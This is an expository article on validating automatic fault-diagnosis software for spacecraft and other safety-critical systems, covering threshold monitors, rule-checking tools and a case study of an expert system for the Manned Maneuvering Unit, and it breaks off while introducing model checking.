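# Validating automatic fault diagnosis systems for spacecraft, aircraft and other safety-critical operations

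## Fault monitors and what it means to validate them

A fault monitor is software that compares measurements from a machine with the values its designers expect, and raises an alarm or starts a response when the two don't match. Spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants use fault monitors because some malfunctions develop faster than a person can react, and others happen where nobody is watching. A fault is a defect or malfunction in a component, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor. Engineers call the whole job fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). The software has to detect that something has failed, identify the failed part, and return the machine to a working state, or at least a safe one. Someone has to check that the software will do this before anyone relies on it, which is awkward because the software matters only when something else has broken.

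Much of the vocabulary comes from spaceflight. The fullest account of American practice is NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012). It is an unapproved draft, but Fitz (2017), in *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management*, describes it as the agency's central authority on terms. Usage still varies. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009) uses "fault" for trouble a spacecraft can recover from and "failure" for trouble it cannot, while NASA uses "fault" for an internal cause of failure. European engineers have the same difficulty, and Rosa, Radu and Girouart (2024), in *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe*, say the main purpose of their handbook is to provide a common view of the subject.

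### From a measurement to a response

A fault monitor for battery temperature, for example, receives a sensor reading every second or so and compares it with a limit. NASA divides detection into a threshold, a filter that tests whether a crossing of the threshold is real, and a notice to the rest of the system. The usual filter is a persistence count, often a "three-strike" counter, which trips the monitor only after three bad readings in a row, because electrical noise or a particle of radiation that flips a bit in memory can spoil a single reading. In its current rules for operating spacecraft, the European standards body ECSS (2025) forbids monitors of this kind from triggering on a single sample.

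If noise pushes one reading in a thousand over the limit, and the readings are independent, the chance that any given three in a row are all over the limit is 0.001³, or one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the readings are independent. A sensor stuck at a high value breaks the limit every time, so requiring more consecutive bad readings won't filter it out.

Engineers have to compromise when they set the limit. Hogan warns that if it is too wide, the hardware may be damaged before the monitor trips, and if it is too tight, the spacecraft reconfigures healthy equipment and loses working time. Engineers can base the limit on the known ways a component fails, or work back from the events they most fear for the whole spacecraft. Neither method gives a limit that stays right forever, because components degrade and the spacecraft changes its mode of operation. Operators on the ground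 therefore need to be able to adjust limits and counts in flight, but each adjustment makes the monitor different from the one that was tested.

Persistence also costs time. NASA defines the "time to criticality" as the time a failure takes to spread from its origin to an effect that irrevocably compromises an objective. The designer has to add up the delays in the sensor, the data link, the computer cycle, the persistence count, the decision and the response, and show that

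total delay < time to criticality.

The worst case for this sum may be a less dramatic fault. In NASA's example, a large propellant leak is easy to detect, but a small one can drain the tank below what the mission needs before a badly designed monitor trips.

When a single unit isn't reliable enough, designers can install three and use the majority result. In a computer with triplex voting, the same mechanism detects a unit that disagrees, isolates it and continues with the other two. The voting circuit can also fail, however. Hogan points out that because voting masks a failed unit, a spacecraft can reach the launch pad with only two of the three working unless the designers have added test points. Voting also protects only against independent failures of parts. Three copies of one design share its errors, so a design error can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables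 several supposedly separate parts at once.

Some monitors detect a missing signal rather than an abnormal reading. The spacecraft in *Learning in Orbit* (2026) has a watchdog timer, a hardware clock that resets the flight computer unless the software restarts the clock at least every 10 seconds. The designers assigned the restart to the computer's lowest-priority task, so if any higher-priority task hangs and ties up the processor, the clock runs out and the computer resets.

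Once a monitor trips, the mildest response is to repeat a command or switch to a spare. The last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft suspends its mission and maintains only the power, temperature and radio link with Earth that it needs to survive. In *Learning in Orbit*, a battery voltage, battery temperature or electronics temperature outside its limits can trigger safe mode, which cuts power to the payload and stops the scheduler. The observatory in *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) responds in two stages. It first turns to face the Sun with a slow roll and then, if necessary, enters safe mode with its payload off. Neither stage requires a diagnosis, and NASA observes that a spacecraft often enters a safe state before anyone has identified the cause.

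### The ladder from device to spacecraft

Safe mode interrupts the mission, so designers arrange fault responses in a hierarchy. ECSS requires the spacecraft to handle each failure at the lowest possible level and to pass it up only when that level cannot cope. The highest level is the ground. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical hierarchy for satellites.

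| Level | How the fault comes to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A device detects its own fault | The device corrects itself and work continues |
| 1 | A device detects a fault that needs outside help | The onboard computer reconfigures it, usually with spare hardware, and work continues |
| 2 | Attitude sensors, which measure where the craft points, disagree with one another | Safe mode |
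| 3 | A software fault sets off the watchdog | Reboot, sometimes on the other computer, then safe mode |
| 4 | A major alarm, such as a weak battery or too fast a spin | Safe mode |

The faulty part is fairly obvious at levels 0 and 1, but at higher levels the origin of the fault is usually unknown. Chanthery and colleagues describe ground operators switching off equipment piece by piece to find it, while the satellite stays out of service for several hours to several days.

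Fault handling can also be divided by urgency. Thales Alenia Space's *FDIR variability and impact on avionics* (2011) describes a scheme for normal operations in geostationary orbit in which the unit's hardware handles faults that become critical within 5 seconds, software handles those that allow up to 24 hours, and the ground handles slower ones. Missions that must not be interrupted need faster levels of recovery below safe mode. Airbus's *AOCS/GNC Autonomy & FDIR* (2019) lists switching to a spare that is already running (under 2 seconds), a warm restart (under 10 seconds) and a cold restart (under 60 seconds).

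### Limits, rules and models

The simplest monitor checks one measurement against one limit. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses such checks for much of its satellite protection, and *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, by Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, lists their strengths and weaknesses. They are easy to write and inspect, and operators can inhibit any one of them (switch it off or block its response) if it keeps giving false alarms. But a limit check does not identify a root cause. When a power supply fails, everything that draws on it goes out of limits, and the operator sees a screen full of red alarms. A check on a single measurement also cannot distinguish a failed component from a failed sensor.

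A rule-based expert system combines measurements using if-then rules that encode a specialist's knowledge. One rule might be to suspect the valve if it has been commanded open but the pressure downstream stays low while the pump is running. An inference engine chooses which rule fires next. This gets closer to a cause, but Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) point out in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the programmer decides the intended result in advance and writes rules to reach it, while the computer has no representation of what the rules are for. No rule covers a case that the specialist never thought of. Hayden and colleagues add that rule sets scale badly because they lack structure, so someone has to manage the dependencies between rules by hand.

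Model-based diagnosis starts from a description of the machine. Livingstone, the diagnosis program that flew in the Remote Agent experiment on the Deep Space 1 probe, represents each component by a set of possible modes, some normal and some failed, and each mode implies certain readings. The program tracks the commands sent to the hardware and predicts the sensor readings. When a reading contradicts the prediction, it searches for a combination of modes that fits both the commands and the readings.

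If a camera cover fails to move on command, a limit check on its position would flag the cover. If the program's model includes the cover's power supply and other readings indicate a supply failure, the program reports a fault in the supply rather than the cover, because a healthy cover without power would not move either. Often the readings fit several explanations. The program then reports an ambiguity group, a set of candidates that the measurements cannot distinguish, ranked by each component's prior probability of failure. Later readings may eliminate some candidates.

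Each design is hard to validate for a different reason. With single limits, a reviewer can read every check but must also consider how the checks affect one another. With an expert system, the interactions between rules are most of the problem. With a model, the search program stays the same from one spacecraft to the next, so the reviewer mainly has to establish whether the model describes the hardware correctly and covers enough of it. Livingstone 2, the version that Hayden and colleagues later tried in orbit, could represent only distinct states such as open and closed. Power varies continuously, so the team left the power system out of the model and continued to monitor the satellite's battery with limit checks.

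### The battery monitors on Earth Observing One

That satellite was Earth Observing One, a NASA craft for imaging the Earth. Its main computer ran a battery monitor, number 50 in the list, that tracked an estimate of how full the battery was. If the estimate stayed below 85% for three consecutive readings, the monitor sent a message. If the estimate fell to between 30% and 70%, the monitor started a stored sequence of commands that switched off equipment to save power and put the satellite into a safe configuration.

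A second monitor ran on a separate processor in the power electronics, as a backup in case the first failed to act. It checked battery voltage and tripped below 25.2 volts, a deliberately looser limit. It then lowered the charging curve and restored several settings to their normal values. It could not switch off equipment in other subsystems because it controlled only the power system. The designers therefore had it overwrite the charge estimate with 50%, which was inside the 30–70% window and would cause the main monitor to start shedding load.

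The backup ingeniously supplies a false estimate to start the load-shedding sequence in two cases that the main monitor would miss. Under the condition that Hayden and colleagues print, a true estimate of 20% would not have called the sequence, because 20% is below the window. They do not explain the lower bound, which may have been there to reject nonsense readings from a dead sensor. An estimate stuck at 90% would not have triggered the main monitor either.

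To check this design, a reviewer has to know that the backup works through the main monitor. If an engineer, years later, lowers the top of the window from 70% to 45% to stop needless load shedding, the main monitor passes its own test with the new limit. The backup also passes, since it still writes 50% when the voltage drops. But 50% is now outside the window, so together they no longer shed any load. The same happens if operators inhibit monitor 50 and forget that the backup depends on it. The code for each monitor contains no reference to the other. Hayden and colleagues call the relationship "implicit" and warn that managing it poorly could have severe consequences. They also note that the backup may trip after the main monitor has already acted, so the designers had to make sure that the two responses would not conflict when run in parallel.

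ECSS now has rules relevant to this kind of arrangement. One detected failure should trigger one monitor, the designers must identify and manage conflicts between recoveries, and the ground must be able to disable any monitor without harming the overall system. However, backup monitors exist because the first one may fail, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

### Verification, validation and the ways to be wrong

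Verification means checking that software meets its written requirements, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the real system. On Earth Observing One, a verification test would lower the voltage below 25.2 volts and confirm that the charge estimate changes to 50%. Validation would check whether the satellite has enough power to survive when its battery is really failing.

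A monitor can pass the first kind of check and fail the second. According to NASA, this happens when an engineer takes a requirement that the system perform some response, picks a set of conditions under which it should work, sees it work, and marks the requirement as met. Nobody has looked for conditions under which it fails. The problem grows when a project treats a whole system as verified because each subsystem has passed alone. That reasoning would miss the link between the two battery monitors.

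A monitor can go wrong in four ways. A false alarm reports a fault that does not exist, and a missed detection leaves a real fault unreported. For a given sensor, a wider limit or a longer count reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real faults or detect them later. In a misdiagnosis, the monitor detects a real fault but attributes it to the wrong part. Finally, the diagnosis can be correct but the response to it harmful.

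Hogan reports a design review that found two of these problems in one place. The only test of an internal data line in a spacecraft's data-handling unit was a regular "heartbeat" write to a register. Any write counted as healthy, whatever data it contained. A short circuit could therefore corrupt the readings passing through the unit without affecting the heartbeat, which would be a missed detection. The attitude and power monitors would then receive bad data and swap out working sensors and actuators (the devices that turn or move the craft). No response replaced the data-handling unit, so a single fault could have left the vehicle out of control even though each subsystem had its own protection.

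Responses to faults can also cause harm. Hogan notes that switching healthy hardware off and on can cause new failures, and that responses running at the same time can interfere with one another. ECSS prohibits continuous toggling between a unit and its spare, and requires the spacecraft to remain safe even if a recovery action fails.

How much harm any of these errors does depends on what the software is allowed to do. With the least authority, it raises an alarm and a person decides how to respond. The ground system for the Carruthers observatory does this when it alerts on-call staff to an out-of-limits reading. With more authority, the software acts unless somebody vetoes the action. Spacecraft operators mostly veto a response in advance, by inhibiting it before a manoeuvre that would trigger it. On Earth Observing One, operators inhibited a monitor that protected the instruments from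 sunlight whenever they had to point the open instruments towards the Sun's direction while the spacecraft was in the Earth's shadow, and switched it on again afterwards. With the most authority, the software acts at once. Under the ECSS rules, once a transition to safe mode has started, only high-priority hardware commands may interrupt it.

A false alarm from software that only advises people wastes their attention, but one from software that acts immediately can end a day's observations, or do worse during a critical manoeuvre. Evidence good enough to validate an advisory system may therefore be far too weak for one that acts on its own. Hogan wants designers and flight operators to decide early how far the software may override commands from the ground. Similarly, the survey *Space AI* (2025) makes the operational use of recovery policies learned from data conditional on verification,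 a safe fallback and clear limits of authority. Handing the problem back to a person also has a drawback. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on RECONFIGURE, a European research project on airliners, rates current practice after an abnormal event as safe but notes that it adds to the pilot's workload.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

Real faults are rare, which makes it hard to tell whether a monitor works. Livingstone 2 ran on the Earth Observing One satellite for at least 143 days, and in that time the satellite had no real fault of a kind the program could diagnose. Most evidence therefore has to come from faults that engineers create.

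Validating a fault monitor requires inventing a great many failure scenarios. NASA counts them by multiplying the number of distinct failure effects by the number of configurations in which each could occur, and expects thousands for a system of moderate complexity. For example, 300 distinct effects in ten configurations make 3,000 scenarios. Allowing two faults at once adds 44,850 pairs, or 448,500 scenarios. Projects rarely write out even all the single-fault scenarios. Engineers usually choose a set by judgement, and NASA admits that the set's quality depends largely on who chooses it. Automation lets teams run many more tests. For the Cassini probe's arrival in orbit around Saturn, the team ran tens of tests on the full system and more than 3,000 automated ones on the core attitude-control fault logic. Automation does not help with failure modes that nobody has listed, and NASA thinks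 any system of even moderate complexity almost certainly has some.

European engineers have had the same difficulty. Martinez Barrio, Kerr and Verhoef (2017) report that participants at a 2015 meeting on spacecraft electronics still found FDIR hard to verify and validate because the problem space is so large. In its guidance for crewed vehicles, NASA also accepts that software cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time.

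A monitor gets information about the machine only through sensors, which can also fail. A failed sun sensor that outputs zero volts looks the same as a working one with a broken input circuit. Chanthery and colleagues point out that engineers usually choose sensors for controlling a system, so the readings may not be enough to isolate a fault. Hayden and colleagues add that spacecraft tend to carry too few sensors for diagnosis because of launch weight. ECSS asks for detection that is independent of normal control, for example through different sensors. Hogan recommends two independent detections before any severe response that a bad sensor could trigger by mistake. Both measures are sensible, but they can require more hardware, which adds its own failure modes to the list of scenarios.

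## Inspecting and testing the rules

Engineers can check the text of an expert system's rules as soon as the rules are written, even if real faults are scarce. This requires no spacecraft or broken parts, and a computer can do much of the checking.

Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, dates the idea to 1982. Until then developers mostly ran an expert system on test cases and judged the answers. That year a group at Stanford University wrote a program to examine the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system for cancer treatment, without running them. It looked for patterns that would be suspicious in any subject, so it needed no medical knowledge. Later checkers extended the list to cover patterns like these:

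| Pattern | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | (1) If the pump is on and the pressure is low, suspect the valve. (2) If the pressure is low and the pump is on, suspect the valve. | The two rules are the same |
| Subsumed | (1) If the pressure is low, suspect the valve. (2) If the pressure is low and the pump is on, suspect the valve. | Rule 2 adds nothing to rule 1 |
| Conflicting | (1) If the pressure is low, open the valve. (2) If the tank is hot, close the valve. | Both conditions may hold at once |
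| Circular | (1) If the valve is shut, the line is blocked. (2) If the line is blocked, the valve is shut. | Each rule leads back to the other |
| Unreachable | (1) If fuel use is high, record a leak alarm. (2) If there is a leak warning, close the tank. | Nothing ever records a "leak warning", so rule 2 cannot fire |
| Missing | (1) If the valve is open and fuel flows, report normal. (2) If the valve is shut and no fuel flows, report normal. | No rule covers an open valve with no flow |

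Preece calls these patterns anomalies rather than faults, because some are harmless or deliberate. The conflicting pair matters only if low pressure and a hot tank can occur together, and someone who knows the hardware has to judge whether they can.

### How the checkers work

*Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems* describes one of the most ambitious checkers, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), which Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues designed at Lockheed to work on any rule language. To find redundant rules, EVA removes each rule in turn, assumes that its conditions are true, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. For the subsumed pair in the table, it would remove rule 2, assume low pressure and a running pump, and still derive "suspect the valve" from rule 1.

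Detecting conflicts is harder because it requires knowing which facts exclude each other. A program can work out that "male" and "not male" are incompatible, but a user has to specify that "male" and "pregnant" are. EVA then tries to prove both facts together by working backwards through the rules to the raw inputs, and reports the combination of inputs that would produce the contradiction.

KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories and later Boeing, works forwards instead. For every conclusion it computes the smallest sets of inputs that lead there, and it reports a contradiction when the inputs that establish one conclusion also establish an incompatible one. Each input can be true, false or absent from a set, so *n* inputs allow up to 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Real rule bases distinguish far fewer sets. KB-Reducer needed about 35,000 sets and ten hours of processor time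 to check one with 570 rules. Boeing ran a later version on seven of its own systems, found various faults and did not meet the worst case.

Preece's checker, COVER, runs the quickest checks first to save time. It looks for errors such as a condition that no input can satisfy, then compares rules in pairs, and finally follows chains of rules. This order also keeps the reports readable, because one duplicated rule makes every chain that passes through it look redundant. Preece and colleagues applied COVER to expert systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services, and the simplest checks found the largest share of the faults.

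### Rules that are consistent but false

Suppose that a battery suffers damage above 45°C, and the only rule about its temperature is "if the battery is above 60°C, stop charging". The rule is not redundant, contradicts no other rule and can fire, so it passes every check in the table. But it does not stop charging until the battery is above 60°C, by which time the battery is already damaged.

Preece considers this a fundamental limitation of all such checkers, because they inspect the form of the rules without access to knowledge about the real world. Johnson's *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, from NASA's Langley Research Center, similarly notes that the checks find only a limited number of error types specified in advance. If a user declared that charging above 45°C is forbidden, a checker could catch the bad rule. But under Johnson's scheme the same experts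 supply both the rules and these declarations, so an expert who is wrong about the battery may well get both wrong.

When COVER searches for missing rules, it tries only combinations of inputs that the existing rules already connect, since most possible combinations would be meaningless. If no rule links heater current to battery temperature, COVER may never report that one is needed.

These checkers also treat rules as logical statements whose order doesn't matter. Many expert systems, however, follow a procedure in which they switch something off, test something else, and then decide. Andert, in *Integrated Design And V&V Of Knowledge-Based Systems*, complained that research had concentrated on static checks that could not validate a real system by themselves. A small program for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's backpack shows how much static checks can miss.

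### The Manned Maneuvering Unit

The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a NASA backpack that let an astronaut fly free of the Space Shuttle using 24 nitrogen thrusters. It had two complete sets of electronics and thrusters, side A and side B. The two sides normally shared the work, but either could fly the backpack alone in a backup mode. After a second failure, the astronaut would have to call for the Shuttle to rescue them.

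Astronauts diagnosed faults in the backpack by hand. Engineers at McDonnell Douglas wrote a prototype to do it automatically, using CLIPS, a rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Rushby and Crow (1990) examined the prototype for NASA in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. They wanted a program that probably still contained mistakes, and the prototype suited them because the engineers had intended it only as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively.

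The program works by table lookup. The backpack's data book lists the thrusters that should fire for each command from the astronaut. A positive pitch command in normal operation, for example, should fire thrusters B1 and F3 on side A and none on side B. If B1 or F3 is off, or any other thruster on side A is on, a rule records a failure and marks side A as suspect. The program then tests both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect side. If both pass, it uses the side that was not suspect. If only one passes, it uses that one, and if neither passes, it tells the astronaut to call for help.

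Of the system's 104 rules, 73 encode the table of thrusters, 14 handle recovery, 7 check the tanks and thrusters by comparing expected with measured propellant use, and 10 print messages or run the demonstration.

Rushby and Crow began by inspecting the code. They ran a checking utility that comes with CLIPS, searched the text with an editor and read the rules by hand. The utility found two different rules with the same name, and a rule that recorded "checking thruster" where other rules tested for "checking thrusters". The inspection also found four facts that the program recorded but never used, and a propellant rule that, unlike all the neighbouring rules, did not check for an existing failure.

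The most instructive of these findings concerns the gyroscopes that hold the backpack steady. Every rule for gyroscope commands requires the automatic attitude hold to be on, except for four rules about rolling, which require it to be off. These four rules are well-formed and looked suspicious only because they differed from the other gyroscope rules. If the programmer had made the same mistake in all of them, there would have been no difference to notice.

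The 73 table rules can contain the same kind of error. If one of them listed F2 where the data book has F3, the program would report a failure whenever the thrusters fired correctly. Rushby and Crow left errors of this kind out of their tests, arguing that static inspection can detect them. The inspector would need the data book to do so.

### An order that nobody guaranteed

Rushby and Crow also tried to show that the program carried out its recovery steps in the right order. Even after studying every rule, they could not reconcile its behaviour with their reading of the code, so they ran experiments on CLIPS itself.

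CLIPS keeps an agenda of rules whose conditions hold, and fires them one at a time. A programmer can give a rule a higher priority so that it fires earlier. Among rules of equal priority, CLIPS fires the most recently eligible first. When the same fact makes several rules of equal priority eligible, the CLIPS manual explicitly leaves their order unspecified. In the version Rushby and Crow used, the rule that came earlier in the file fired first.

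The backpack program depended on this accident. After flagging side A as suspect, it switches to side A's backup mode, which makes two kinds of rule eligible to fire. One kind compares the thrusters with the table and fires only if they disagree. The other marks side A as good. No rule records that a side has passed its test, so the program treats a side as good if no test rule has fired to stop it. The test rules therefore have to be tried first.

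In the original file, the test rules came before the recovery rules. Rushby and Crow set up a case in which side A was faulty in both normal and backup modes, and the program flagged side A as suspect, tested it and classified it as bad. When they moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, without changing any rule, the program again flagged side A as suspect but classified it as good without testing it.

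A later version of CLIPS could have caused the same failure without any change to the program. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger, because the tests passed on the version in use. Johnson lists sensitivity to firing order among the common weaknesses of rule-based systems and notes that it doesn't always mean there is an error, though in this program it did. The proper fix was to give the test rules a higher priority, but the program already used eight priority levels, enough to trigger a warning from the checking utility. Rushby and Crow suggested adding a test mode to CLIPS that would shuffle rules of equal priority, so that a program relying on their order would be likely to fail in testing instead of in service.

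### Eleven classes of input

With 24 thrusters that can each be on or off, there are about 16.8 million patterns for every command, so a tester needs some way to choose among them. Rushby and Crow used a method by the software researchers Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand, which groups inputs that the requirements treat alike and the code processes alike. If the grouping is right, either every input in a group works or none does, so one test per group is enough. Proving that the grouping is right for every possible error would be as hard as proving the program correct, so in practice the method covers only the errors the tester had in mind.

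Their analysis gave eleven classes. Eight of them cover the recovery procedure, which has four possible outcomes for each of the two sides that might be suspect.

| Input | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 1 | Endless loop |
| More than one command | 1 | Reports normal operation without testing |
| One command, both sides good in normal mode | 1 | Correct |
| One command, a failure, both sides good in backup | 2 | Correct |
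| One command, a failure, both sides bad in backup | 2 | Correct |
| One command, a failure, only the suspect side good in backup | 2 | Premature report of a coupled failure |
| One command, a failure, only the other side good in backup | 2 | Correct |

To check the grouping, they wrote a generator that produced combinations of thruster settings and ran thousands of cases through seven of the classes. They ran two to five cases through each of the other four, which were mirror images of classes already covered. The program failed in four of the eleven classes.

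The endless loop occurs when there is no command. If a thruster fires without one, the program should report a fault, but its rules for this situation make it loop forever without reporting anything. An astronaut would surely want to know that a thruster is stuck on, and a monitor that has hung can't report anything else either.

When several commands are given at once, no test rule applies, and the program reports that all is well because it counts the absence of a failure as success. Rushby and Crow print the log of one such run. The inputs combined a rotation with a push in a straight line, the attitude hold was on although its gyroscope was off, and only one of the two thrusters that side A needed for the push was firing. The program fired five rules and reported only that sides A and B were on.

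They admit that attitude hold without a gyroscope makes no sense, though a broken switch could produce it. The other half of that input, simultaneous rotation and translation commands, is much more ordinary, and the data book describes how the real backpack responds to it. An astronaut who turned while moving forward would therefore have had no fault detection for as long as both commands lasted.

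The program had no formal specification, so Rushby and Crow wrote one, largely from what the code did, and included this missed detection in the requirements. They specified, as an exception, that the program should declare a side good without checking the thrusters if more than one command was present. The program would therefore have passed a test of that case against the specification. They came to see its treatment of multiple commands as too restrictive while experimenting with a second version in another language.

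The premature report is less serious. The program reports a "coupled" failure (its term for when both sides work in backup mode) after the suspect side passes its backup test but before it has tested the other side. If the other side then fails, the report was wrong. The program still chooses the working side, but the misdiagnosis could mislead an astronaut who acted on the first message.

One well-chosen test per class would have revealed each of these errors. The thousands of extra cases mainly supported the claim that inputs within a class behave alike.

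Other weaknesses were in the design, so testing the rules would not have found them. The program assumes that a side can fail in normal mode and still be healthy in backup mode. Rushby and Crow thought this unlikely for the real hardware, because NASA described the backpack as able to tolerate only one failure. If they were right, testing the suspect side first exposes the astronaut to wrong thruster firings for little benefit. They suggested going straight to the other side's backup mode and testing the suspect side only if that failed.

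The simplified model could also have caused false alarms. To make small corrections in attitude, the real backpack pulses its thrusters for 10.6 milliseconds, three times a second, so they are on about 3% of the time. A monitor that took a single reading would usually find them off when the table listed them as on. Even three independent readings would all fall between pulses about nine times in ten, so the three-strike counter common on spacecraft would not have helped much. This problem never arose in practice because the real backpack's gyroscopes are inside the control electronics, where the program could not have read their signals.

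### What counts as a path through the rules

Testers of ordinary software often try to run every path through a program at least once. The code shows where each branch leads, so they can list the paths. Rules have no such layout. Rushby and Crow illustrate the difficulty with five rules, based on an example by the computer scientist James Kiper:

1. If A, then B.
2. If B, then C.
3. If B and C, then D.
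4. If A, then D.
5. If C and D, then E.

The obvious diagram, with an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first rule's conclusion is a condition of the second, can mislead testers. Here the arrows run from 1 to 2 and 3, from 2 to 3 and 5, and from 3 and 4 to 5, which gives four routes to rule 5: 1-2-3-5, 1-2-5, 1-3-5 and 4-5. Only 1-2-3-5 can happen as drawn. The route 1-2-5 never establishes D, and 4-5 never establishes C. The route 1-3-5 skips rule 2, which establishes the C that rule 3 needs. A tester who took the diagram literally would look for three impossible tests and overlook that rules 2 and 4 can trigger rule 5 together.

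Lockheed's tools used arrows of this kind as a step towards a diagram of firing sequences. Rushby and Crow could not see where the information about sequence came from. They also found that the worked example in Chang and Stachowitz's *Testing Expert Systems* had arrows between rules that shared no facts. In the backpack program, the same few facts recur in dozens of rules, so the simple method connects nearly every rule to every other rule.

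Kiper solved this by drawing an arrow only where firing one rule actually makes the next one eligible to fire. These arrows are accurate but hard to compute, because they depend on all the rules that have fired before. If a rule needs both X and Y, a rule that supplies X makes it eligible only on paths where Y is already true.

The execution flow graph that Rushby and Crow propose is a compromise between the two. Each rule is a node, and an arrow from rule *m* to rule *n* has to meet two conditions:

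- Wherever *m* records a kind of fact that *n* tests, the two must match.
- The conditions of *m* and *n* must not openly contradict each other.

If *m* records both X and Z, for example, and *n* requires X without Z, there is no arrow, although the simple method would draw one. A second pass groups arrows that satisfy a rule only in combination, such as those from rules 2 and 4 to rule 5. A path is a sequence of arrows from a starting rule to a final one, and full coverage means testing every path. For the five rules, every path found this way is a sequence that can happen.

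The graph for the part of the backpack program that recovers from a failure on side A had four real paths, one for each combination of results in backup mode. These matched the classes already found by the other method. The graph also had eight paths that no run could follow. Two came from clumsy coding, since the programmer had used two separate flags to record whether side A was working. The other six were there because the graph lacked some facts about the program, such as that only one side can be suspect at a time. Someone still has to check that each seemingly impossible path really is impossible.

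The method's definition does not allow cycles, which keeps the number of paths finite. But a program stuck in an endless loop normally fires the same rules repeatedly, and a graph without cycles can't represent that. Path coverage of this kind would therefore not have been a good way to find the program's worst response to a missing command.

### Lockheed's checker on the same program

*Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed also tried EVA on the backpack program. The two examinations suit different errors. EVA first translates a program into formal logic, and according to Preece the translation keeps only the features of CLIPS that work as logical statements. A checker like EVA is therefore well suited to finding misspelled facts and dead-end conclusions, but it cannot find errors that depend on the order in which rules fire, because the translation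 leaves that order out.

The backpack program has rules for every individual command but none for combinations of commands. A checker should be good at finding missing rules, but Preece notes that EVA looks only for certain symptoms of them, such as a value that no rule mentions. EVA could also prove that a program never violates a condition that the user has declared. If somebody had declared that the program must never pass a side without testing it, EVA would have had a condition to check, though perhaps no information about the order in which the rules fire.

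Lockheed later stopped developing EVA, partly because it was written in Prolog, which made it hard to move to other computers.

### Whether the language was to blame

To test their understanding of the program, Rushby and Crow rewrote it in BASIC, a simple language. Their version took about 100 lines, compared with 1,467 for the 97 CLIPS rules that did the same work. In BASIC, they could write the comparison between thrusters and table once and reuse it, whereas CLIPS needed a separate rule of up to 18 lines for each combination of command and mode.

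The comparison makes the BASIC program look a little better than it is. Some of its lines contain a long string of conditions, Rushby and Crow had not tested every command, and they admit in a comment that one of the error checks doesn't work. Still, a reviewer can read 100 lines in an afternoon and see the order of events in the code. The program also rejected missing and multiple commands with an error message.

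They concluded that rule languages are badly suited to fault detection and recovery. Most of that job is a fixed procedure, and a programmer who writes a procedure as rules can control the order in which they fire only indirectly. They called it a "dangerous" delusion that people can understand rules without knowing how the inference engine will execute them. A useful program for the real backpack would have to be far larger than the prototype, and they did not believe any known technique could assure the reliability of such a program in CLIPS. They recommended model-based diagnosis for working out which component has failed, the part of the job that does need artificial intelligence.

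Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), at NASA's Johnson Space Center, had already argued the opposite in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*. They held that verifying rules is possible, and may even be easier than verifying conventional code, provided that developers document their requirements properly. They thought the problem was how people built expert systems, which they describe in a companion paper in the proceedings compiled by Denton, Freeman and Vereen (1987), *Third Conference on Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*. A typical project began with a request for a program "to do just what Charlie does". A programmer then interviewed Charlie and built prototypes until one seemed right, which left no written requirement to test against.

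Their remedy came from Apollo and the Shuttle, where panels of users, independent experts, developers and managers reviewed the procedures for handling each problem and agreed on a set of flight rules. A rule in an expert system can look very much like a flight rule, so a similar panel can check the code almost directly. The inference engine is a separate program that engineers can verify independently of the rules. Because each rule is a separate piece of knowledge, the rules should be fairly easy to examine, both by hand and with automated tools.

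The disagreement is mainly about that last claim. If rules are independent, a panel can approve them one by one. The rules in the backpack program were not independent. The rule that declared side A good and the rules that tested side A were each reasonable on their own, but they ran in the wrong order. Johnson likewise thought that code reviews work less well on rules, because reviewers look at each piece separately and find the interactions hard to picture. Culbert and colleagues conceded that tracing every route to a conclusion is very difficult, and that a rule-based system needs complete retesting after each change because programmers can't easily divide it into modules.

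Better documents would have prevented some of the backpack errors but probably not all. A panel that included astronauts might well have objected to the assumption of one command at a time, or to testing the suspect side first. But McDonnell Douglas had written down the one-command assumption, and the code never checked it. The warning about firing order was also in the CLIPS manual, as Culbert and Riley, among others, pointed out to Rushby and Crow.

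The case against rule languages rests on one small prototype, which Rushby and Crow call singularly ill-suited to CLIPS. They did not regard it as artificial intelligence in any meaningful sense, because it follows a fixed procedure and never searches for an explanation. A program that weighed uncertain evidence about dozens of components might look better as rules and much worse in BASIC. Culbert later held, with French and Hamilton in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, that reliability comes from disciplined programming and testing throughout development, as it does for any software. Rushby and Crow would not have disagreed, but they thought that a language for life-critical work should help programmers maintain that discipline. They proposed that NASA rewrite a few significant rule-based programs as conventional software and see which versions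 were smaller, faster and more reliable.

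## Proving properties by model checking

The backpack program went wrong when its rules fired in an order that its programmers had no reason to test. Model checking tries every order. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes down a property that should always hold. A program called a model checker then looks for violations in every state the system can reach. If the search finishes without finding one, it has proved the property for that model. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead to it, called a counterexample.

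### A monitor with four states

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per second from a valve and raises an alarm after two bad readings in a row. The valve is either healthy or stuck, and a stuck valve stays stuck and gives only bad readings. Operators can send a reset, which replaces that second's reading and sets the count of bad readings back to zero, but has no effect once the alarm is on. The valve's two states and the monitor's three make six combinations, and the system can reach four of them.

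| State | Valve | Monitor | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy | No bad readings | A, or B if the valve sticks |
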